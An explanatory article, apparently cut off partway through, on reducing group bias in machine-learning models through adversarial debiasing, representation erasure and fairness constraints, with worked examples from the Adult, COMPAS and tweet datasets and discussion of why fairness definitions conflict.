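# Adversarial training, fairness constraints and post-processing as ways to reduce bias in model outputs, and why their gains are often specific to one dataset

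## What these techniques try to correct, and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how models treat groups of people differently. A bank, court or employer trains a model on records of past cases, then uses it to make decisions about new people. If the records differ by sex, race or age, the model's decisions and mistakes usually differ too. Methods for narrowing these differences include adversarial debiasing, fairness constraints and post-processing. All three start by measuring the difference, and choosing how to measure it is harder than it looks.

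Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to predict from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right in 86% of 16,281 test cases, but its errors differed by sex. It missed 265 of the 590 women who earned over $50,000 (45%), compared with 37% of the men who earned that much. It also wrongly predicted a high income for 9.2% of the lower-earning men but only 2.5% of the lower-earning women. A lender who used the prediction as a stand-in for creditworthiness would reject a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and approve a larger share of lower-earning men than of lower-earning women.

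The same model is more accurate for women (93%) than for men (83%). Only 11% of the women in the test set earned over $50,000, so a model that predicted "no" for every woman would be 89% accurate for them. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in their own logistic regression and traced it to the $50,000 cut-off, which was the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994. Overall accuracy can therefore hide the errors that matter to the people affected, so fairness research uses more detailed measures.

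### The quantities and the four definitions

The protected attribute, here sex, is the characteristic that defines the groups whose outcomes are compared. Each person has a true label, which is positive (over $50,000) or negative. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. In this test set, it is 30% for men and 11% for women.

Most classifiers produce a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of a positive label. A threshold turns the score into a decision. For example, a score above 0.5 might give the prediction "over $50,000". The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who get a positive decision, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who get one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, since more truly positive and truly negative people score above it.

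Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true label, Ŷ for the decision and R for the score, with 1 meaning positive. Four definitions of fairness then cover most of the literature on the three techniques:

- Demographic parity: every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.
- Equalized odds: every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
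- Equal opportunity: every group has the same true positive rate, while false positive rates may differ. This keeps only the y = 1 half of equalized odds.
- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of p, a share p has a positive label, in every group. P(Y = 1 | R = p, A = a) = p for every p and a.

The gap is the difference between groups in the rate that the chosen fairness definition compares. For the income model, the demographic parity gap is 17 percentage points, because 25% of men and 8% of women get a positive prediction. The equal opportunity gap is only 8 points (63% against 55%). A claim that a method "halved the bias" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which gap was halved.

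Demographic parity can be checked without knowing the true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. A common variant uses the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference, with 0.8 as the lowest acceptable value. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trace this rule to Californian employment regulators in 1971. In the census data behind the income example, the ratio of women's to men's rates of high income is 0.36. All four kinds of classifier that Besse and colleagues trained on those data produced predictions with an even lower ratio.

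Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. An employer could satisfy parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, since that predictor's rates of positive decisions would differ too. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, but because it compares error rates measured against recorded labels, it guarantees little if past arrests or diagnoses recorded one group's outcomes wrongly.

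### Why the definitions conflict

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the first conflict with a hypothetical bank that has 8,000 mortgage applicants. The base rate of repayment is 33% among the 6,000 experienced workers and 10% among the 2,000 young workers. The bank shortlists applicants with a fairly good classifier, which has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

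| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 2,000 | 200 |
| Shortlisted among those who would repay | 1,600 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Shortlisted among those who would not repay | 400 (10%) | 180 (10%) |
| Shortlisted in total | 2,000 (33%) | 340 (17%) |
| Share of the shortlist who would repay | 80% | 47% |

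The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 16 percentage points. To reach parity without changing decisions about experienced workers, the bank would have to shortlist about 667 young applicants. Only 200 young applicants would repay, so at least 467 of those shortlisted would not, and the false positive rate for young workers would rise from 10% to at least 26%.

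In a group with base rate p, the rate of positive decisions is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their rates of positive decisions differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR carries no information. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a model that shortlists 30% of good risks and 30% of bad risks in both groups, which meets both definitions but is useless to the bank.

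The better-known conflict is between calibration and equal error rates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions together for scores before any threshold is applied: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for truly positive people, and the same for truly negative people. The last two conditions are equalized odds restated for scores.

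Their proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If y is the average score of the group's positive members and x that of its negative members, then p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p). With y = 0.6 in both groups, x is 0.17 for a group with a base rate of 30% and 0.05 for one with a base rate of 11%. When base rates differ, x can be the same in both groups only if y = 1, which makes x = 0 and means the score predicts everyone's label perfectly. So all three conditions hold together only under perfect prediction or equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which rules out nearly satisfying all three in an ordinary case. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's.

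For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a companion equation. It uses precision, the share of positive decisions that turn out correct:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Hold precision at 74% and the true positive rate at 60% for both sexes, and put in base rates of 30% and 11%. The false positive rates come out at 9.0% for men and 2.6% for women. The real income model had 9.2% and 2.5%, with a precision of 75% for men and 73% for women. Most of its gap in false positives is thus what the arithmetic forces on any model with roughly equal precision. (Whether the base rates themselves are just is another matter, and no equation settles it.)

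Chouldechova wrote in response to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, and with equal precision and equal true positive rates, Chouldechova's equation gives black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. A "positive" is bad for the person here but good in lending, which causes a fair amount of confusion when people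 compare results across datasets.

The most accurate possible score is calibrated for every group, and ordinary training tends to come close to calibration without a fairness constraint, provided group membership can be inferred from the data. When base rates differ, such a model will generally have unequal error rates. A developer who wants equalized odds therefore has to depart from the result of ordinary training and give up some calibration.

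### Why deleting the protected attribute does not close the gap

Hiding the attribute from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, mostly fails because other features, known as proxies, carry the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies in lending, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes the same point about location in hiring. The census data contain a more direct proxy for sex, a family relationship column whose possible values include "Husband" and "Wife".

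Besse and colleagues tested the remedy on those data by training a logistic regression, a decision tree and a gradient boosting model (an ensemble of many small trees) with and without the sex column. Removing the column barely changed the accuracy or the ratio between women's and men's positive predictions. They also ran a check that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination, in which only a person's recorded sex is switched to see whether the decision changes. The check found no discrimination, although the gap between the groups had not narrowed. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not help either.

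Deleting the group attribute from a model's inputs can even make bias harder to correct. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the label depends on a hidden quantity that is higher on average in one group. The model receives the group r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity. Ordinary training gave both a positive weight, about 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would leave a gap between the groups because u still correlates with group. When they trained for demographic parity instead, the model learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r. The negative weight on r subtracts the group's influence from u, which the model could not do without r as an input.

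How strong a proxy is depends on how one measures it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features together and measure proxy strength by how well it does. This catches combinations of features that look harmless individually. Sharma tests single features, looking for any value or range of values where one group is concentrated. An average correlation can miss a value that only some members of a group have but nobody outside it does. Sharma also warns against a fixed cut-off such as "95% certain of membership", because it would overlook most proxies for small minorities. Reaching that cut-off takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

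### Where the three techniques act

A developer can intervene before, during or after training. Adversarial debiasing acts during training. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the model's output or internal representation, and the model is trained to make that prediction fail. Fairness constraints also act during training, but they minimise error subject to an explicit limit on the gap between groups, without a second network. Both methods require control of the training process.

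Post-processing adjusts a model's scores or decisions after training, often through group-specific thresholds. It leaves the model unchanged, so it also works on a score bought from an outside vendor. Hardt and colleagues' version needs only the score and the person's group at the moment of decision, but working out the adjustment beforehand requires labelled data. The fourth option is to reweight the data before training.

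In adversarial debiasing, the developer builds an adversary and trains it alongside the model. This method comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In computer security and image recognition, "adversarial training" usually means something different: training a model on inputs that someone has altered to fool it, so that it resists attackers. Adversarial debiasing involves no attacker or malicious input.

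### The datasets that recur

Experiments on these techniques return again and again to a few tables of data:

- Adult holds 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000. It is the source of the income example, and Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it, despite its age and its unusual cut-off.
- COMPAS holds risk scores and two-year reoffending records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. Chouldechova's analysis covers 6,150 of them.
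- German Credit sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. Ceccon and colleagues compare applicants over 25, of whom 73% are good risks, with younger ones, of whom 58% are.
- The American Community Survey tasks are five prediction problems (income, public health insurance, change of address, employment and commuting time) that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. The income task alone has 1.66 million people for 2018, and the data come separately for each state and for each year from 2014, so researchers can fit a correction in one place and test it in another.

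## Adversarial training against a network that guesses the group

Adversarial debiasing makes measuring bias part of training. Zhang and colleagues described a general method for this and applied it to the income model whose errors differed by sex.

### How one training step works

Zhang and colleagues call the decision-making model the predictor. Training adjusts its weights, W, to reduce its loss, L_P, which measures how far its predictions are from the true labels. The adversary has its own weights, U, and a loss, L_A, which measures how badly it guesses the protected attribute. The adversary receives the predictor's score rather than the yes-or-no decision, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change.

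The developer selects a fairness definition by choosing what else the adversary receives:

- For demographic parity, it receives the score alone. If it can guess sex from that, men and women must have different distributions of scores.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label. In the Adult test set, 85% of people earning over $50,000 are men, compared with 61% of the rest, so the label alone already says something about sex. The predictor cannot change that. It can only reduce what its score adds.
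- For equal opportunity, it receives the score alone but trains only on people whose true label is positive.

A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. At each step, the procedure moves U against the gradient of L_A, which makes the adversary better at guessing. It moves W against the following combination, where every gradient is taken with respect to W:

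∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The task gradient, ∇L_P, makes the predictor more accurate. The projection is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops the predictor from gaining accuracy in a way that also makes the group easier to guess. The term with α moves the weights to raise the adversary's loss, and the developer sets the strength of this push by choosing α.

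Suppose a predictor has only two weights, with a task gradient of (1, 2), an adversary's gradient of (1, 0) and α = 0.5. For a small step, the losses change in these proportions:

| Terms used | Movement of W | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Task gradient and α term | (−0.5, −2) | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Task gradient and projection | (0, −2) | −4 | 0 |
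| All three | (0.5, −2) | −3.5 | +0.5 |

Without the projection, the group still becomes easier to guess even if the α term is kept. Using the projection alone should keep the adversary's loss level, but in practice each step estimates the gradients from a small random batch of people, and Zhang and colleagues expected that noise to end up helping the adversary unless something counteracted it.

The method works with any predictor trained by gradient-based methods, and the protected attribute can be continuous, such as age. Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022) applied the same update to a translation model in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*.

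### What a beaten adversary guarantees

The theoretical guarantee rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's group before seeing their score R, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The lowest loss any adversary can achieve using the score is H(A | R), which is smaller than H(A) if the score carries any information about the group. So if the best possible adversary cannot get below H(A), the score is independent of the group, and any single threshold gives demographic parity. The same argument holds for equalized odds with H(A) replaced by H(A | Y), the uncertainty that remains once the true label is known.

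An adversary at this limit does no better than chance, which is not always 50%. Guessing "man" for everyone in the Adult test set would be right 67% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the adversary is the best possible guesser and the predictor has beaten it completely. Zhang and colleagues also proved that training ends in this state if it converges, but only by assuming that the adversary's loss is convex in the weights U and concave in the weights W (roughly, bowl-shaped in U and dome-shaped in W). They acknowledged that most neural networks do not satisfy this assumption. The guarantee is also weaker if the adversary is limited. For example, beating an adversary that can only fit straight lines shows that the score has no linear relationship with the group, but other relationships may remain.

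### The result on the Adult data

For the income task, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression for equalized odds. Their adversary was nearly as simple. It could learn to sharpen the score into something close to a yes-or-no decision at 0.5, so that it responded to differences in decisions and not only in scores. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The errors changed as follows:

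| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly predicted to be high earners | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 (6.5%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 (7.0%) |
| High earners missed | 265 of 590 (44.9%) | 263 (44.6%) | 1,194 of 3,256 (36.7%) | 1,416 (43.5%) |
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. The remaining 1.1-point gap is within sampling error because the test set has only 590 high-earning women.

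The false negative gap closed, almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men and correctly identified two more high-earning women, which is very close to levelling down. If a lender had used this prediction, a high-earning woman would have had almost the same chance of getting a loan as before.

The debiased model labelled more women as high earners, but nearly all of the additional labels were for women who earned less than $50,000. As a result, only 51% of the women it labelled high earners really were, compared with 78% of the men. Chouldechova's equation implies that this precision must differ between groups with equal error rates but different base rates, so debiasing replaced unequal error rates with unequal precision.

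### Adversaries that read the internal representation

A neural network converts its inputs into a list of intermediate numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from them. A developer can give the adversary the representation instead of the output. This is a stricter test, since the representation usually contains more information than the final score. It also allows one organisation to remove group information from the data and others to train whatever models they like on the result.

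Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, built an early version of this method from four networks. An encoder produces a representation of the data, from which a predictor estimates the label, an adversary guesses the group, and a decoder reconstructs the original data. Without the predictor and decoder, the encoder could defeat any adversary by producing the same numbers for everyone. Training alternates between improving the adversary and improving the other three networks while making the adversary worse. On the Adult dataset and about 100,000 hospital records, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than an earlier method based on clustering in most of the settings they compared.

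Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, used a simpler method called gradient reversal. They added a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns to guess the group, while the encoder, receiving the opposite signal, learns to make guessing harder. λ plays much the same role as α, but this update has no projection term.

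Their main interest was in the people used to train the adversary, who can be a separate and much smaller sample than the one used for the main task. Three of their results on Adult are useful in practice:

- Training the adversary only on high earners did most to equalise true positive rates, and training it only on low earners did most to equalise results among low earners, as the definitions predict.
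- An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps much more than one trained on the dataset's natural mix, and results varied less over ten repeated runs. Accuracy also fell further.
- In most cases, knowing the sex of just 500 people, or 1.5% of the training data, was enough for a significant effect.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best possible adversary's score is a ceiling on the demographic parity gap of any classifier that other people later train on the representation, even one designed to discriminate. The score is the sum of the shares of each group that the adversary identifies correctly, minus 1, so pure guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Suppose a classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a demographic parity gap of 0.2. An adversary could copy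 it by guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected. That adversary would identify 60% of each group correctly and also score 0.2. The best adversary must score at least as high as this copy, so the classifier's gap cannot exceed the best adversary's score. A similar proof covers equalized odds.

The copying adversary uses only the classifier's decisions, which matters for methods like Zhang and colleagues', where the adversary receives only the output. Madras and colleagues point out that if such an adversary is optimal, training against it is equivalent to adding the gap itself to the loss as a penalty. In that case, a developer could add the penalty directly instead of training a second network.

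To test whether the protection carries over to new tasks, Madras and colleagues used insurance and medical records for over 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder for equalized odds on one task, predicting a measure of mortality risk. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its representations for ten new tasks, each predicting claims for a particular medical condition. The sum of the gaps between age groups in false positive and false negative rates was smaller than for a classifier trained on the raw data in all ten tasks, and less than half as large in five. When the adversary had received only the model's final output during training, the sum was larger than with the raw data in four of the ten tasks.

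This is good evidence for putting the adversary on the representation if others will reuse it. However, the new tasks came from the same set of patients, so the experiment does not test transfer to another population. The representation also retained some information about age. A separate classifier predicted whether a patient was over 70 with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the more common answer.

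### Why training is unstable

Adversarial training uses two networks with opposed losses, so each update to one changes the problem the other is solving. Zhang and colleagues described their method as "touchy" and reported that the wrong settings quickly made it diverge. On the Adult data, even when training converged, the model often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they were aiming for.

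They fixed this by setting α to √t, where t is the number of training steps so far, and shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t. The push against the adversary then grows relative to the task gradient, but its effect on the weights at each step shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so training can settle.

Edwards and Storkey traced the instability to an imbalance between the networks. If the adversary is much too good, its gradient is weak and the encoder learns little. If the adversary is poor, its gradient contains no useful information about where the representation reveals the group. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates whenever its accuracy exceeded 90%, and the encoder's whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

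Giving both groups equal weight is a more principled remedy, because the standard loss can mislead an adversary when one group is much larger. Beutel and colleagues did this by sampling equal numbers from each group, and Madras and colleagues by averaging the adversary's error within each group before combining the two averages. Madras and colleagues still saw uneven results at some settings, which they attributed to unstable training.

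Instability also makes the method more dependent on the dataset. Developers have to tune α or λ, the size of the adversary and the schedule on their own data. The theory gives no reason to expect the same settings to work on other data.

### When a fresh classifier succeeds where the adversary failed

If the adversary guesses the group no better than chance, the representation may contain no information about the group, or this particular adversary may have failed to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, distinguished these cases by training a new classifier, which they call the attacker, after adversarial training.

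Their data were tweets, and their main tasks were to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user and whether it was positive or negative. They labeled tweets as positive or negative by their emojis, which they then removed from the text. The protected attributes were the writer's race, gender and age, with race inferred from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

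A classifier trained directly on the tweets could identify race with 83.9% accuracy. The attacker reached 64.5% using the representation of a network trained to predict sentiment without an adversary. With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to chance, but the attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%. Its accuracy was higher, 59.7%, on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For the mention task, attackers identified race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%, although the adversary's accuracy was near 50% each time.

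Madras and colleagues' ceiling on the demographic parity gap depends on the adversary's score, which is twice its accuracy minus 1 when the two groups are the same size. An accuracy of 49% suggests that no classifier built on the representation could have a noticeable gap, but an accuracy of 56% means that a gap of 12 points is possible, and the attacker's own predictions have one. The sentiment model's gap could be much smaller, since it doesn't have to use the information about group.

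The most likely explanation is that the adversary lagged behind the encoder, which kept changing during training, whereas the attacker has time to learn from a fixed encoder. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out that the encoder had only memorised how to hide the group in its training examples, because attackers also succeeded on those examples. They found that the tweets whose group attackers identified most reliably contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

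An obvious response is to make the adversary stronger, and Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways:

- Larger adversaries helped with gender and age but not with race when predicting sentiment. In a deliberately unbalanced version of the race data, they made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 61% to between 64% and 69%.
- Raising λ had mixed effects, and values above 5 stopped the model from learning its main task at all.
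- Using five adversaries with different starting weights brought the attacker down from 56.0% to 54.8% for race and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender. Two adversaries made the result for race slightly worse, and with ten the model could not learn its main task.

No setting was best for every task, and none removed the leak completely. Developers also could not be sure they had tried a strong enough adversary. The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) likewise notes that when data is released, a later user with a more powerful model than the original adversary may be able to recover the protected attribute.

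An attacker's accuracy can also be specific to one dataset. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and then tested the attackers on other collections of text. After adversarial training, the attackers identified gender and age with 53% to 54% accuracy on new tweets from the original collection. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy mostly fell to around 50%, though it was 55% for age in blogs. Even without adversarial training, an attacker that identified age with 68% accuracy in the original collection dropped to about 50% or 51% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample.

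The gender and age labels covered only 436 Twitter users, which makes accidental patterns easy to find. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original corpus had 2.8 million users, so the leak there is still evidence against trusting the adversary's own accuracy. Together, the two papers support training a fresh classifier on the finished representation and then checking it on text from other people and other sources, which is a stricter test than either the adversary or the attacker alone provides.

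### Removing group information without an adversary

If the aim is only to stop linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, from predicting the group, a developer can remove the group information by direct calculation after training. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation, then removes the direction the classifier uses. That classifier now gives everyone the same answer. A new linear classifier can often still find the group along another direction, so INLP repeats the two steps until new classifiers fail to predict the group.

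Many of INLP's repeated projections are unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' average representations. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the representation less.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear predictor of the group can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. For the usual kinds of loss, replacing each person's representation with their group's average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are identical, everyone then has the same representation, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

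Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least, measured by mean squared distance. For a representation x with average μ, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here the matrix W (unrelated to the predictor's weights) rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the direction along which the rescaled data vary with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, there is only one such direction to remove. The calculation doesn't use competing networks or α, and it cannot diverge.

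Its guarantee covers only the group averages, so a neural network can still recover the group from other differences. Every linear score will have the same average in both groups, but if men's scores are more spread out than women's, a threshold above the average will still select more men. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to go further by using neural classifiers to find what to remove in each round, but this gives up the exact solution that makes the linear case attractive.

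He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identify two more limits. The averages are equal only on the data used to calculate the transformation, so even linear protection can fail on new data. And equal averages overall do not mean equal averages among people with the same true label. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds again. Suppose that men and women have the same average representation within each label, m₁ for positive labels and m₀ for negative ones. A group with base rate p then has an overall average of p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and two groups' averages differ by

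(difference in base rates) × (m₁ − m₀)

That is zero only if the base rates are equal or m₁ = m₀, and if m₁ = m₀, the representation is useless to a linear classifier for the main task. LEACE equalises the groups' overall averages, so when base rates differ it has to either leave group differences among examples with the same label or destroy the linear signal for the task.

He and colleagues confirmed this with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, the protected attribute was still detectable after LEACE among people with the same task label. They propose a variant that equalises the averages within each label instead. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether a chest tube was present. With the variant, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost under LEACE, and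 the leak within labels was about the same as with LEACE. The variant is therefore the better choice for developers who want something nearer to equalized odds, but fitting it requires both the true label and the protected attribute for the same people.

### Training without group labels

Developers often have no record of people's groups, because of privacy rules or because people are reluctant to disclose them. In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) replace the missing labels with a guess about which examples the model handles by shortcut. They attach a small classifier to each layer of a language model and train it to predict whether the main model will answer correctly, without telling it the correct answer. If a classifier can predict this confidently from one layer's representation, they assume that the model is relying on a superficial feature. They mark those examples as biased, along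 with any that the model gets wrong. An adversary at each layer then learns to tell marked examples from unmarked ones, and gradient reversal trains the model to make them indistinguishable.

Yin and colleagues tested this on predicting sentiment in tweets, with race as the protected attribute. For the language model BERT, it reduced the difference in true positive rates between groups by 10.6% and accuracy by 0.5%, compared with ordinary training. To decide when to stop without using group labels, they chose the latest round of training that kept at least 98% of the best accuracy.

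The theoretical guarantees do not apply here, because the adversary never learns to guess the group. The method can narrow a gap between groups only if the shortcuts it finds happen to match group differences, which can vary between datasets. A developer would still need group labels for some people to check whether it worked. Beutel and colleagues got significant improvements from 500 labelled people, so collecting a small labelled sample and training an ordinary adversary on it may often be a better use of the effort.

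## Fairness constraints that limit the gap during training

If an adversary receives only a model's output, training against the best possible adversary is equivalent to penalising the gap itself. Fairness constraints take this more direct route by writing the gap into the training problem as a limit:

minimise error(h) subject to |gap(h)| ≤ ε

Here h is a classifier from a family the developer has chosen, such as logistic regressions or decision trees, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. The problem is hard to solve, but ε is easy to interpret, unlike the α and λ of adversarial debiasing. For demographic parity, ε = 0.05 means that the groups' rates of positive decisions may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

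### Why training cannot follow the gap directly

Gradient-based training relies on small changes in the weights producing small changes in the quantity it minimises, but a rate of positive decisions changes in jumps. If new weights raise a woman's score from 0.46 to 0.47 and the threshold is 0.5, neither the decision about her nor the gap changes. When her score crosses 0.5, the rate for the 5,421 women in the Adult test set jumps by 1/5,421. The gradient of the gap is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it cannot guide changes to the weights.

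Classification error has the same defect. Ordinary training avoids the problem by minimising a smooth loss that bounds the error from above, so a low loss guarantees few errors. A gap is harder to bound because it is one rate minus another. An upper bound requires an overestimate of the first rate and an underestimate of the second, and limiting the gap in both directions also requires a lower bound. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tried an existing pair of such bounds on a small artificial dataset. No classifier satisfied both unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, although the largest possible gap is 1.

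Developers commonly either constrain a smooth quantity that usually rises and falls with the gap, or convert the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems.

### Smooth stand-ins

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with d(x), a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. It is positive for a "yes", negative for a "no", and larger for people further from the boundary. Their constraint limits the covariance between this distance and the group:

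−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

N is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and z̄ is the first group's share of the data. With two groups, the covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between their average distances, so the constraint keeps those averages nearly equal. For linear models, the whole problem is then convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Only training uses group membership, so the finished model does not need it to make decisions.

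The developer can also write the constraint as a penalty by adding a multiple of the covariance to the loss. For each limit c, some multiple leads to the same model. With a penalty, the developer chooses how much each unit of covariance adds to the loss instead of how much covariance to allow.

Zafar and colleagues tested the constraint on Adult and on 41,188 records from a bank's marketing campaign. Tightening c brought the groups' rates of positive decisions closer together, often with only a small loss of accuracy. On Adult, this moved some men out of the positive class and some women into it. On the bank data, where the groups were clients aged 25 to 60 and everyone else, it only took positive decisions away from the better-served group. This levelling down occurred because it reduced accuracy the least.

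As a remedy, they reversed the problem and minimised the covariance subject to a limit on the loss, either overall or for each individual. Individual limits can guarantee that nobody in the better-served group loses a positive decision. The model then has to add positive decisions in both groups, and it was less accurate for the same degree of parity.

### When the stand-in is satisfied and the gap remains

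Two groups can have equal average scores but different rates of positive decisions. Suppose a model approves anyone with a positive score, and four men score 1, 1, 1 and −3 while four women score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the model approves three men and one woman. If we subtract 2 from every score, the averages are still equal, but the model approves no men and one woman. Lohaus and colleagues proved that adding the same number to every score never changes the covariance, although it can greatly change the gap in approval rates.

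They then trained models with the limit set to zero and measured both quantities on test data, averaging over ten runs. The flexible models, unlike the linear ones, can learn curved boundaries.

| Data and model | Difference in average score, before → after | Demographic parity gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.86 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
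| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 |
| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| Celebrity photographs, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Celebrity photographs, flexible | 0.46 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

The flexible model on Adult met the constraint almost perfectly but did not reduce the gap. Lohaus and colleagues' explanation is that such models can change the scores of a few selected people. A handful of extreme scores can equalise two averages while nearly everyone's decision stays the same. The linear model on Adult closed the gap, but by predicting a low income for almost everyone. Its error was 24%, the same as that of a model that always predicts a low income.

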